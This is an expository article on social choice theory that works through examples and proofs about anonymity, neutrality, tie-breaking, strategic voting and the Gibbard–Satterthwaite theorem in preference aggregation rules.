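# Anonymity, non-manipulability and scalability as requirements on preference aggregation

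## How a preference aggregation rule works

A preference aggregation rule is a procedure for turning many people's preferences into one collective result. Elections, hiring committees, prize juries and the polls that rank college sports teams all use such rules. Social choice theory, the field that studies these rules, goes back to the eighteenth-century Frenchmen Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, and took its modern form around 1950 in the work of the American economist Kenneth Arrow.

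Anyone who designs a preference aggregation rule, whether for a public election or for a decision aid (a tool or procedure that collects preferences and recommends or decides an outcome), is likely to want three things from it. Anonymity means that all voters count the same. Non-manipulability means that no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, abstaining or voting twice. Scalability means that the rule stays workable as the number of voters and options grows. Whether one rule can have all three properties is a hard question.

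### Voters, options and profiles

Suppose n voters are choosing among m options. In the standard model, each voter submits a ballot that ranks all the options from best to worst, without ties. The list of these n ballots is called a profile. An aggregation rule is a function that assigns an outcome to every possible profile.

Outcomes come in three forms. A choice rule picks one option, a ranking rule puts all m options in order, and a lottery rule gives each option a probability of being chosen. For example, drawing one ballot at random and electing its top option is a lottery rule. Theorists call a rule resolute if it always gives exactly one outcome. Because counts can tie, a resolute rule usually needs a built-in tie-break.

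The function takes reported preferences as input, and a voter may have reasons to misreport theirs. Under the usual definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* spells out, a rule is the mapping from ballots to outcomes, not the instructions for computing it. Two counting procedures that always produce the same outcome from the same ballots therefore implement the same rule, even if one takes a second and the other a year.

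### One profile, several winners

Take nine voters and three options, a, b and c.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 3 | b | c | a |
| 2 | c | b | a |

Plurality counts only first places. Option a has four, b has three and c has two, so a wins. But five of the nine voters put a last, so a would lose a head-to-head vote against either b or c by 5 to 4. Borda started from this kind of problem in *Mémoire sur les Élections au Scrutin*. He wrote that everybody believed the plurality winner was the one the electors wanted, and that he knew of nobody who had ever objected.

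His own remedy, now called the Borda rule, gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. Option b wins with 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 12 points, while a gets 4 × 2 = 8 and c gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7.

Condorcet preferred to look directly at the head-to-head votes. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Here the winner is again b, which beats a by 5 to 4 and c by 7 to 2.

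The Kemeny rule returns a whole ranking. For every possible order of the options, it counts how many times a voter disagrees with that order about a pair, and it selects the order with the fewest disagreements. Here that order is b, c, a, with 10 disagreements, since two voters disagree about b and c, four about b and a, and four about c and a. The next best is b, a, c, with 11. Ranking the options by their plurality and Borda scores as well gives three different orders from the same nine ballots: a, b, c under plurality; b, a, c under Borda; and b, c, a under Kemeny.

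Borda and Condorcet agree on b only because of the particular numbers in this example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which the three approaches pick different winners. Candidate A has the most first places, with 8. Candidate C beats each rival head-to-head, though it beats B only by 11 to 10. Candidate B has the highest Borda score, 44 against 38 for C, largely because all 21 voters prefer B to the fourth candidate, D. Unlike Condorcet's test, Borda's rule takes the size of each head-to-head victory into account, and people still disagree about whether the size of a victory or the victory itself matters more.

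The Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats each of the others head to head, can lose real elections too. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, print the ballots of Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022. Mary Peltola had the most first places, 75,756, and won the official count. The count used instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice. Nick Begich finished last because he had the fewest first places, 53,834. But he was the Condorcet winner, because 87,989 voters ranked him above Peltola while 79,434 ranked her above him, and he beat the third candidate, Sarah Palin, by a much wider margin.

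Fox and Bruyns cite a comparison by McCune and McCune in which any two of the methods compared picked the same winner in the large majority of US ranked-ballot elections. Plurality and a variant of Borda agreed least often, in about 76% of elections, so the choice between those two rules decides the winner in roughly one election in four.

### Judging a rule by its properties

When two rules pick different winners from the same ballots, the ballots alone cannot determine which winner is right. A rule therefore has to be justified by how it behaves in general.

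Nine voters ranking three options can produce 6⁹ = 10,077,696 different profiles. A resolute choice rule, which always picks a single winner, can assign any of the three options to each profile, so the number of possible rules has about 4.8 million digits. Nearly all of these rules are absurd, but there are too many to reject one at a time.

Theorists state a requirement precisely enough to test, call it an axiom, and ask which rules satisfy it. Axioms in this sense need not be self-evident, and Grossi (2021) warns in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* that no axiom on his list is beyond question.

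For example, a rule may be required to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Plurality fails this requirement on the nine-voter profile, and Borda fails it on the 21-voter profile. The Kemeny rule always meets it. If the Condorcet winner were below the top of the Kemeny ranking, swapping it with the option directly above would change the order of only that pair. A majority prefers the new order, so the total number of disagreements would fall. But the Kemeny ranking already has the fewest disagreements, so the Condorcet winner must be at the top.

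A single profile where a property fails is enough to show that a rule lacks it, while proving that a rule has the property requires an argument that covers every profile. Some theorems also cover every possible rule. A characterisation theorem shows that only one rule (or one family of rules) meets a given list of axioms, and an impossibility theorem shows that no rule does.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

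Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's preferences are consistent, a problem that led to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Three voters are enough to produce one. If the first ranks a > b > c, the second b > c > a, and the third c > a > b, then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by 2 to 1. There is no Condorcet winner, and plurality, Borda and Kemeny all give a three-way tie.

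When the majorities in a cycle are unequal, the Kemeny rule can break the cycle by overriding one of them. Grossi works through a profile of 60 voters in which a beats b by 33 to 27, b beats c by 42 to 18, and c beats a by 35 to 25. The Kemeny ranking is b, c, a, with 76 disagreements. It respects the two larger majorities and overrides the narrow one for a over b. This is a sensible repair, but Arrow asked whether some cleverer method could avoid the need for one.

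Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, published in 1950, showed that none could. In the form that textbooks now prefer, the theorem concerns ranking rules for at least two voters and at least three options. The rule must accept every possible profile and must always return a consistent order, though it may place options level. No such rule meets all of these conditions:

- If every voter prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
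- The collective order of x and y depends only on how the voters order x and y, and not on where they put anything else. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No voter is a dictator, someone whose every preference becomes the collective one whatever the others think.

(The 1950 paper has two weaker-looking conditions in place of unanimity, and derives unanimity from them with the help of independence.)

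Dictatorship satisfies every condition except the ban on dictators. Voting pair by pair satisfies every condition except a consistent collective order, because it can produce cycles. The Borda rule always returns an order but violates independence. In the nine-voter profile, for example, if two of the three voters who rank b, c, a switch to c, b, a, no voter's ranking of a against c changes. But c's score rises from 7 to 9 while a's stays at 8, so c moves above a in the collective order.

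Independence is the condition people most often want to drop. Arrow defended it with the example of a candidate who dies after the ballots are cast. He argued that one should cross out the dead candidate's name and count what is left, and that it would be odd if the winner among the surviving candidates depended on when the death occurred. Under the Borda count, the winner can depend on whether the name is crossed out before or after points are assigned.

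Arrow's theorem is the model for the impossibility results about anonymity and non-manipulability. It shows that for any non-dictatorial rule there is some profile at which a condition fails (for independence, a pair of profiles). It does not show that the rule fails at every profile, or at the ones that tend to come up. Arrow wrote of majority voting that the "paradox need not occur", only that some patterns of preference produce it. The nine-voter profile produces no cycle, because its majority ordering is b over c over a.

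According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice, if all profiles were equally likely, cycles would become more common as n and m grew and would occur regularly in large electorates, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Election data suggest that cycles are rare in politics. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-ballot elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, and all 328 Australian elections. One of the two American exceptions was a 2022 school board race in Oakland, which produced a cycle in which Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

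Condorcet winners are less common when small groups choose among many options. Todd and Volić found one in only 73.62% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. The polls that had one averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Some of the other polls must have had ties, which are common in small groups, rather than cycles, so the share with cycles is smaller than the figure suggests. Still, a committee decision resembles these polls much more than it resembles an Australian state election, so the political figures are a poor basis for designing a committee's decision aid.

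### Two axioms and a practical demand

Anonymity and non-manipulability are standard axioms, like Arrow's. Each is a condition on the function from profiles to outcomes, and one can ask which functions satisfy it. Plurality, Borda and Kemeny are all anonymous because each uses the number of voters who hold each ranking and ignores who they are.

The nine-voter profile already allows manipulation. Under plurality, a wins, which is the worst option for the two voters who rank the options c, b, a. If both pretend that b is their favourite, b wins by 5 to 4, which they prefer. If the rule breaks ties in favour of b, only one of them needs to misreport for b to win. The exact axiom, strategyproofness, is about a single voter who misreports.

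Scalability, by contrast, began as a practical concern. Borda favoured ranked ballots over a series of head-to-head elections because the number of elections grows quickly, from 3 for three options to 190 for twenty. Applying Kemeny's rule by checking every order takes far more work, since three options have 6 possible orders, ten have 3,628,800, and twenty have about 2.4 billion billion. Voters also find it hard to rank a long list of options that they can barely tell apart. No single axiom captures all these difficulties, but computer scientists later developed exact measures for the separate parts in a field called computational social choice. *Disappointment in Social Choice Protocols* (2013) still described the field as young and fast-growing.

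## What anonymity requires and what it rules out

An aggregation rule is anonymous if exchanging ballots among the voters never changes the outcome. If Ana and Ben swap ballots and everyone else keeps theirs, the outcome must stay the same, whatever ballots were cast. Checking two-person swaps is enough, because any rearrangement of the ballots (a permutation of the voters) is a series of such swaps.

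Equivalently, a rule is anonymous if its outcome depends only on how many voters cast each ballot. Moving ballots between voters doesn't change the counts, so any rule that depends only on the counts is anonymous. Conversely, if two profiles have the same counts, each ballot in the first can be paired with an identical ballot in the second. The second profile is then a rearrangement of the first, so an anonymous rule must give both the same outcome. With nine voters and three options, the roughly ten million possible profiles reduce to 2,002 tallies, and an anonymous rule needs only one outcome per tally.

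### What anonymity is not

Non-dictatorship is a weaker condition than anonymity. With two or more voters, an anonymous rule cannot have a dictator, because the outcome would change if the dictator swapped ballots with someone who had a different favourite. But a rule without a dictator can still favour someone. Suppose a chair has two votes and three ordinary members have one each. The members can outvote the chair by 3 to 2, so the chair is not a dictator. If the chair and one member back a while the other two back b, a wins by 3 to 2. If the chair then swaps ballots with a supporter of b, b wins by 3 to 2, so the rule is not anonymous.

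Weighted voting usually breaks anonymity in this way, though not always. If three shareholders have 3, 2 and 2 votes and a motion needs 4 to pass, any two of them can pass it and none can do so alone, just as under majority rule with one vote each. This rule is anonymous because anonymity depends only on how ballots map to outcomes, and the unequal weights don't change that mapping here.

Neutrality is the corresponding condition for options. It requires that if the names of the options are swapped on every ballot, they are swapped in the same way in the outcome. A two-thirds requirement for amending a constitution is anonymous but not neutral, since it favours the existing text, while a dictatorship is neutral but not anonymous.

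Anonymity is different from ballot secrecy, which is about who can find out how a person voted. A show of hands with one vote each is anonymous even though it is public, and shareholders can vote in secret with very unequal weights, which violates anonymity. Anonymity also doesn't guarantee equal satisfaction. If the same 51 people outvote the same 49 on every question, the 49 never get their way, although majority rule gives all 100 the same power.

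### Equal roles with unequal effects

Kenneth May, the American mathematician who gave majority rule its best-known justification in 1952, thought "equality" was the more usual name for anonymity. In *Equitable Voting Rules* (2018), Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues argue that equality can mean something weaker. In their example, nine voters are divided, in order, into three counties of three. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives choose between policies A and B by majority. If voters 1 to 5 support A and voters 6 to 9 support B, A wins the first two counties and therefore the election. If voters 5 and 9 swap ballots, B wins the second and third counties and therefore the election, still with only four votes.

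So the county system is not anonymous, yet no voter has a privileged position in it. Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule equitable if, for any two voters v and w, some rearrangement of the whole electorate puts v in w's place without ever changing the result. If v and w are in different counties, exchanging the two counties does this. A dictatorship is not equitable, because any rearrangement that puts an ordinary voter in the dictator's place changes some results.

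The drawback of this weaker symmetry is that small, well-placed groups can win. Four of the nine voters are enough if two are in one county and two in another, and in large county systems the share needed falls towards a quarter. Bartholdi and colleagues also describe a university whose staff each belong to one department and one university-wide committee. If one whole department and one whole committee agree, their choice wins, and otherwise the majority decides. With 100 staff in a ten-by-ten grid of departments and committees, 19 people can decide the outcome.

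Under an equitable rule, a group needs at least √n voters to force a result, which here means 10. The argument is simplest when voters sit in a circle and the rule ignores rotations. Any two groups that can each force a result must overlap, or they could force opposite results. Rotating a winning group S by any number of seats gives another winning group, which must overlap with S. Each of the n rotations therefore moves some member of S to a seat held by a member of S. Each ordered pair of members corresponds to only one rotation, and there are |S|² such pairs, so |S|² is at least n.

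*Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (2024) observes that systems of representative democracy rarely satisfy anonymity, which is a good reason to take the weaker notion of equity seriously. It also reports Kivinen's result that, among rules satisfying a close relative of equity, the anonymous ones are exactly those that resist various forms of manipulation by groups.

### May's theorem

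May proved that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness means that if an option wins or ties and one voter then switches to it, it becomes the sole winner. Holliday and Pacuit (2023) give a short proof of the theorem in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*.

Suppose p voters prefer a, q voters prefer b, and any others are indifferent. Anonymity means that only these numbers affect the result. If p = q, swapping the names a and b leaves the tally unchanged. Neutrality then requires that a wins exactly when b does, so the result is a tie.

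Now let p be larger than q, and suppose that b wins or ties. If we exchange the names of the options, neutrality implies that a wins or ties when q voters prefer a and p prefer b. We reach the same tally from the original one if p − q voters switch, one at a time, from a to b. Positive responsiveness makes b the sole winner after the first switch and keeps it the sole winner after each later one. This contradicts the result from neutrality, so a must win alone, as it does under majority rule.

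All three conditions are necessary. A dictatorship violates only anonymity, the two-thirds requirement violates only neutrality, and a rule that always declares a tie violates only positive responsiveness. When n is odd and nobody is indifferent, rules that always name one winner need only a weaker form of responsiveness, under which extra support never turns a winner into a loser. Grossi proves the theorem in that form. The county system with nine voters meets the weaker condition and is neutral, so anonymity is the only one of May's conditions that it fails.

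The theorem holds under a weaker condition than full anonymity. Bartholdi and colleagues show that majority rule is still the only possibility, however large the electorate, if every ordered group of six voters is interchangeable with every other. Their proof relies on the classification of finite simple groups.

### Why anonymity, neutrality and a single winner can clash

May's theorem allows ties, but an election for one post needs a single winner. Suppose two voters choose between a and b under a rule that is anonymous, neutral and resolute, meaning that it always picks one winner. The first voter ranks a above b, the second ranks b above a, and the rule picks, say, a. If we exchange the names of the options, b wins by neutrality. But the new profile is the old one with the two ballots swapped, so a still wins by anonymity. The same contradiction follows if the rule picks b, so no such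 rule exists. Manning (2025), in *A tour of social choice theory*, states the general result that with two options and an even number of voters, no anonymous, neutral and responsive rule can avoid ties.

In 1983 the economist Hervé Moulin found that, with m options and n voters, an anonymous, neutral and resolute choice rule exists if and only if m cannot be written as a sum of numbers greater than 1 that divide n, with repeats allowed.

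Take n = 6 and m = 5. Both 2 and 3 divide 6, and 2 + 3 = 5, so no rule exists. To see why, put a and b in one ring and c, d and e in another, and rename every option as the next one in its ring. Starting from the ballot abcde and renaming over and over gives six ballots:

- abcde
- badec
- abecd
- bacde
- abdec
- baecd

One more renaming leads back to abcde. If each of the six voters casts a different one of these ballots, renaming the options only changes which voter casts which ballot. Anonymity then requires the winner to stay the same, but neutrality requires it to become the next option in its ring. Since every option moves, no option can win. The same construction works whenever m splits into rings whose sizes divide n.

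The other half of the proof appears in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020), by the computer scientist Lirong Xia. A profile's symmetries are the renamings of the options that leave its tally unchanged. A renaming that moves any option changes every ranking, so the ballots fall into batches whose sizes are multiples of the number of symmetries, and that number therefore divides n. The options also fall into clusters, each made up of options that the symmetries turn into one another. By a standard result of group theory, the size of each cluster divides the number of symmetries, and so divides n too. The cluster sizes add up to m, so if m is not a sum of divisors of n greater than 1, some cluster has just one member, an option that no symmetry moves. The rule can elect that option, and elect its counterpart wherever the same tally appears under other names.

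With n = 7 and m = 3, a rule exists because the only divisor of 7 greater than 1 is 7 itself, which is larger than 3. A tie-break in Xia's paper provides such a rule. It counts how many voters cast each of the six possible rankings, keeps the rankings whose count no other ranking shares, and uses the most common of these to decide between the tied options. With seven voters, at least one ranking always has a unique count, because if every count occurred at least twice among the six rankings, the total number of voters would be a multiple of 2 or 3, and 7 is neither.

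This tie-break treats all voters alike but can give silly results. Suppose two voters rank abc, one acb, one bac, two bca and one cab. Under plurality, a and b tie with three first places each. The only ranking whose count no other ranking shares is cba, with zero votes. It places b above a, so b wins, even though four of the seven voters prefer a to b.

### The stricter condition, and papers that mix up the two

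Sometimes symmetry forces a much worse choice. Suppose two voters rank three options as abc and bac. Exchanging a and b swaps the two ballots, so by the earlier argument neither a nor b can win. Moulin's condition allows an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule here, because 3 is not a sum of 2s, but any such rule has to elect c, which both voters rank last.

Pareto efficiency excludes such results, since it forbids choosing an option when every voter prefers another. Requiring it makes the condition stricter. An efficient, anonymous, neutral and resolute choice rule exists exactly when gcd(n, m!) = 1, meaning that no prime number up to m divides n. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2015) credits Moulin with this version too. If a prime p up to m does divide n, the voters can be split into p equal groups. All voters rank the same p options on top,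 with each group using a different rotation of one order, and rank the rest below in one fixed order. Efficiency restricts the winner to the top p options, but the rotation moves every one of them, so none can be the sole winner.

The table below applies both conditions to small groups. "Inefficient only" means that symmetric resolute choice rules exist, but each violates Pareto efficiency at some profile.

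| Voters | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | inefficient only | none | inefficient only |
| 3 | efficient | none | inefficient only | inefficient only |
| 4 | none | inefficient only | none | inefficient only |
| 5 | efficient | efficient | efficient | none |
| 6 | none | none | none | none |
| 7 | efficient | efficient | efficient | efficient |

Bubboloni and Gori's *Breaking ties in collective decision making* (2017) confirms that the stricter condition also applies, even without efficiency, when the outcome is a full ranking without ties. A choice rule can respect a symmetry by electing an option that stays in place, but a ranking rule must also order the options that move. With the ballots abc and bac, for example, a symmetric ranking can put neither a above b nor b above a.

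Some papers misstate these conditions. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) gives gcd(n, m!) = 1 as Moulin's condition for choice rules in general, without mentioning efficiency. Two voters and three options are a counterexample, since the gcd is 2 but a rule still exists, though an inefficient one. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) makes a smaller error in its introduction, which states that the impossibility for rankings holds only if m is greater than the smallest divisor of n above 1. The condition should be "greater than or equal to", because the impossibility already holds for two voters with opposite rankings of two options. The general theorem in the same paper gives the correct condition.

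Large elections rarely have numbers of voters and candidates that allow an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule, because voters usually need not rank every candidate. Xia's example is New York City's 2021 Democratic primary for mayor, which had 13 candidates and let voters list up to five. Suppose every voter lists just one candidate, seven candidates get x votes each and the other six get y votes each. Rotating the seven among themselves and the six among themselves moves every candidate but leaves the tally unchanged. Any number of voters from 30 up can be written as 7x + 6y, so no such rule exists for an electorate of that size.

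### Breaking ties

Bubboloni and Gori prove that Borda and Kemeny, which are both neutral and anonymous, can produce ties except when there are two options and an odd number of voters. Breaking ties by a fixed order of the options, such as alphabetical order, keeps anonymity but gives up neutrality, while letting a fixed voter decide, often the chair, does the reverse. Drawing lots treats voters and options equally in terms of probabilities, but it makes the rule a lottery, so the ballots no longer determine the winner. Feys argues that when the tied options are truly symmetric, the tie must either stand or be broken by something outside the ballots.

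However, many tied options are not truly symmetric. Two candidates can have equal Borda scores but differ in the full tally, and breaking such a tie with a fixed order or a casting vote violates neutrality or anonymity unnecessarily. In a 2020 paper, Xia estimates how often this happens. If all rankings are equally likely and a scoring rule such as plurality or Borda uses one of these two tie-breaks, the chance of violating anonymity or neutrality can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. With three options, the tie-break based on unshared counts reduces that chance to the order of 1/n^1.5 or less. For 10,000 voters, ignoring constants, these rates are one in a hundred and one in a million.

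Xia's later work removes all the avoidable failures. A most equitable rule preserves anonymity and neutrality at every profile where any way of breaking the original rule's ties could preserve them. Such a rule always exists. It can be built by sorting the profiles into families that differ only in the names of voters and options. In one profile from each family, the rule elects a tied option that keeps its name under every renaming that leaves the ballots unchanged. The same choice, renamed to match, then applies to the rest of the family. The construction fails only where such renamings move every tied option. With the ballots abc and bac, for example, Borda gives a and b 3 points each and c none. Swapping a and b leaves the same two ballots, so only c stays in place, and c is not one of the tied winners. A designer still needs a lottery or a fixed order for such cases.

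*Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2024) extends the method to ballots that rank or approve only some of the options. Along with the winner, the algorithm outputs a certificate showing whether both symmetries held at the actual profile. If they did not, no rule could have preserved them there. For a committee that has to explain a close result, this certificate is probably more useful than the higher probability of satisfying both symmetries.

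### Whether votes should count equally

Xia cites writers who call anonymity and neutrality "minimal demands". Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) are less sure about anonymity. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, they treat an AI system as an aggregation rule that turns the stated preferences of n stakeholders into an output, and they raise two objections to requiring that rule to be anonymous. The first is that stakeholders may be affected to very different degrees and so deserve different consideration. The second is that a system can be perfectly anonymous while ignoring every stakeholder.

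The second objection is correct but easy to meet, because anonymity was always meant to be combined with other requirements. Bachmann and colleagues turn next to participation, the condition that no voter gains by staying away, as a first step towards guaranteeing real influence. Participation does not exclude the rule that ignores everyone, since under that rule voting and staying away lead to the same outcome. Pareto efficiency does exclude it, and so does the requirement that every option wins at some profile. In May's theorem, positive responsiveness excludes it.

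Unequal stakes are a harder problem. A new bus timetable matters more to someone who commutes on the route every day than to someone who drives. Anonymity requires treating the n voters equally but does not restrict how they are chosen, so a designer can limit the vote to people who use the route. This works well when it is clear who is affected. Otherwise, it gives each person a weight of one or zero even though stakes vary by degree, and whoever decides who can vote may have more influence than any voter.

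The other reply is to give up full anonymity and publish the weights. Bachmann and colleagues accept that different groups may need different weights at different stages, and they want a democratic process to settle them, for instance a deliberative council with expert advisers. Open weights are at least available for criticism, which the hidden weights of a badly drawn county map are not. But someone has to measure the stakes, and people have an obvious reason to exaggerate their own. The decision about weights also needs a voting rule, and equal votes are hard to avoid there, because nobody has yet justified any other weights. (Where people can vote under several names, there is a separate argument about equal votes, which concerns manipulation more than fairness.)

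Bubboloni and Gori formalize the open version by dividing the voters into subcommittees and requiring anonymity only within each one. A president's vote, for example, may count differently from the other members' votes, which all count the same. With m options, an efficient, neutral and resolute rule of this kind exists exactly when no prime up to m divides the size of every subcommittee. A president is a subcommittee of one, so any committee with a president meets this condition. Six equal members choosing among five options have no resolute rule that is both anonymous and neutral. If one of the six becomes president, the committee can keep any efficient, anonymous and neutral rule it already uses, and the president's special status need only matter when that rule produces a tie.

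## What non-manipulability requires and why anonymous rules fail it

The most obvious way to game an aggregation rule is to misreport one's preferences. Suppose three voters rank four options under the Borda rule, which gives the options on each ballot 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from top to bottom. Two of the voters rank the options b, a, c, d. The third, Carla, ranks them a, b, c, d. If all three report honestly, b beats a by 8 points to 7. But if Carla reports a, c, d, b, then b loses the two points she would have given it, and a wins by 7 to 6. Carla puts b last because it is a's only serious rival, even though it is her second choice.

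### Strategyproofness

The axiom against misreporting is strategyproofness, which a resolute choice rule f satisfies if no voter, at any profile, can get an outcome they prefer by reporting a false ranking. Endriss (2024) states this in symbols in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*. Let R be a profile containing voter i's true ranking Rᵢ, and let (R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ) be the same profile with ballot R′ᵢ in place of Rᵢ. The rule is strategyproof if there are no i, R and R′ᵢ for which Rᵢ ranks f(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ) above f(R).

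Under a strategyproof rule, an honest ballot is at least as good for the voter as any other, whatever ballots the others cast, so voters don't need to guess how the rest will vote. Game theorists call such a ballot a dominant strategy. Majority rule between two options is strategyproof because the only possible lie is to vote for the option one likes less. With more options, the axiom becomes very hard to satisfy, because a single profitable lie at one profile violates it.

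Misreporting is not the only way to game a vote:

- Several voters can misreport together when none of them could change the result alone.
- A voter can stay at home, since under some rules an extra honest ballot makes the outcome worse for the person who casts it.
- One person can cast several ballots under different names.
- Someone can nominate a copy of an option. If three voters prefer x to y and two prefer y to x, x wins under Borda by 3 to 2. Add y′, which everybody places directly below y, and y beats x by 7 to 6.
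- Whoever controls the agenda can choose the order of the votes. If majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, any of the three wins a series of two votes by entering last.

Strategyproofness takes the list of voters and options as fixed, so most of these need axioms of their own.

### Whether manipulation does any harm

*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* (Conitzer and Walsh, 2016) uses "manipulation" only as a technical term for strategic misreporting, though the word sounds like an accusation. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2008) argues that democrats should not worry about manipulation at all, and answers the complaints that it is dishonest and that it makes collective decisions opaque.

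When critics pointed out how easily voters could exploit his rule, Borda replied that it was "only intended for honest men". Dowding and van Hees respond with the American presidential election of 2000. In Endriss's simplified version of the Florida vote, 49% of voters put Bush first, 40% put Gore first, and 11% rank Nader first, Gore second and Bush last. Bush wins under plurality, but if Nader's supporters vote for Gore, Gore wins with 51%. A Nader supporter who does this is voting for the best result she can get. Dowding and van Hees think this is no more dishonest than buying beer when one can't afford champagne, and they show that plurality permits no other kind of manipulation. Carla's ballot is harder to defend in this way, because she ranks c and d above b without wanting either of them to win.

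In his 1973 doctoral thesis, the economist Mark Satterthwaite objected that strategic voting is unequal and inefficient, makes the preferences of voters and their representatives opaque, and adds randomness to the result. Dowding and van Hees blame all of these problems on missing and unequal information rather than on manipulation itself. They count it as a democratic virtue that voters who might gain by manipulating have a reason to learn how the rule works and what other people want. They also cite Nicholas Miller's finding that, under some procedures with successive votes, strategic voting by everyone can lead to results that suit everyone at least as well as naive voting would.

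The result can also be bad when everyone votes strategically. Suppose Carla's two opponents guess her plan and respond by reporting b, c, d, a. Now b and c have 6 points each, and a and d have 3. If the tie-break favours c, it wins even though all three voters prefer both a and b. Nobody could tell this from the ballots, because every ballot ranks c second. Endriss gives this loss of information as one of the main reasons to want strategyproofness, along with the effort voters waste on working out how to respond to one another.

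Manipulation also favours some voters over others, even when their votes count equally. To succeed, a voter generally has to know the other voters' preferences and understand how the rule works, as Dowding and van Hees themselves point out. Survey data from British elections suggest that richer people vote strategically more than poorer people, and older people more than younger ones, though education makes little difference.

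As with Arrow's theorem, a rule that fails at some profiles need not fail at the actual one. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he argued that no result can count as the will of the people, since voters can manipulate any reasonable rule and nobody can tell whether they have. But the defence of manipulation doesn't carry over easily from national politics to a decision aid. People who use one for ten minutes are unlikely to learn much about each other, and the organiser often wants to know what they really think as well as which option wins. A designer therefore has more reason than a democratic theorist to want honest ballots.

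### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about resolute choice rules that accept every profile and under which at least three options can win. If such a rule is strategyproof, meaning that no voter can gain by casting a dishonest ballot, it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win. With two or more voters, an anonymous rule has no dictator, so an anonymous rule of this kind cannot be strategyproof.

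A different kind of ballot would not help. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the result from a more general theorem about games in which each player chooses an action and the actions together determine the outcome. The actions can be rankings, scores, ticks next to names or anything else. Gibbard showed that only games with a dictator or fewer than three possible outcomes guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever their preferences.

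### A proof for two voters and three options

The conflict with anonymity has a short proof in its smallest case. Suppose Ana and Ben choose among a, b and c under a rule f that is resolute, anonymous, Pareto-efficient and strategyproof. Let f(abc, bac) be the winner when Ana reports a > b > c and Ben reports b > a > c.

For any two options x and y, let z be the third. Say that x beats y if f(xyz, yxz) = x. Pareto efficiency excludes z, since both voters prefer x to it, so the winner is x or y. By anonymity, swapping the two voters' rankings doesn't change the winner, so exactly one of x and y beats the other.

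Three options make three such contests. Either one option wins two, another wins one and the third wins none, or each option wins one. In both cases some option wins one contest and loses one. Call that option b, and label the other two so that a beats b and b beats c.

Since a beats b, f(bac, abc) = a. Suppose Ana changes her report from bac to bca. Both ballots still rank b above c, so Pareto efficiency excludes c. If b won, Ana could get her favourite by reporting bca when her true ranking was bac, which strategyproofness forbids. Therefore f(bca, abc) = a.

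Since b beats c, f(bca, cba) = b. Now suppose Ben changes his report from cba to cab. Both ballots rank c above a, so Pareto efficiency excludes a. If c won, Ben could get his favourite by reporting cab when his true ranking was cba, which strategyproofness again forbids. Therefore f(bca, cab) = b.

Suppose Ana reports bca and Ben's true ranking is cab. If Ben reports cab, his last choice, b, wins. If he reports abc instead, his second choice, a, wins. He gains by lying, so f is not strategyproof.

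The Borda rule, for example, can be manipulated. If Ana truthfully votes bac and the only other voter votes abc, a and b get 3 points each, and a wins the alphabetical tie-break. If Ana instead reports bca, b still gets 3 points but a gets only 2, so her favourite, b, wins.

### From the small case to the general theorem

The proof assumed Pareto efficiency, but any strategyproof rule that is onto (every option wins at some profile) is efficient. The argument relies on strong monotonicity, which requires that a winning option x still wins after voters change their ballots without moving any option from below x to above it.

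Endriss proves that every strategyproof rule is strongly monotonic. Suppose the voters change their ballots one at a time, and one voter's change makes y win instead of x. Then a voter could gain by misreporting, so the rule is not strategyproof. If the new ballot ranks x above y, a voter with that true ranking would gain by reporting the old ballot. If the new ballot ranks y above x, so did the old one, and a voter with the old ranking would gain by reporting the new ballot.

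Because the rule is onto, x wins at some profile. By strong monotonicity, x still wins if every voter moves it to the top and reorders the other options in any way, so x wins whenever it tops every ballot. Suppose that every voter prefers x to y but y wins. If every voter then lifts x to the top, y must still win, because x was already above y and so no option has overtaken y. But x must also win, because it now tops every ballot. Demuynck (2025) uses this contradiction in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* to establish efficiency for two voters, and the same argument works for any number.

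The result for Ana and Ben extends to more options because everyone can rank the extra ones at the bottom in the same order, where Pareto efficiency prevents them from winning. It also extends to any even number of voters if half of them copy Ana and half copy Ben. If the half with Ben's true ranking could gain by lying together, then if they switched to the lie one at a time, at least one switch would benefit the voter making it.

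A longer argument is needed when the number of voters is odd or the rule is not anonymous. Demuynck follows a 2001 proof by Arunava Sen, which starts with two voters and does not assume anonymity. The winner must always be one of the two voters' favourites, and checking the cases shows that it is always the same voter's favourite.

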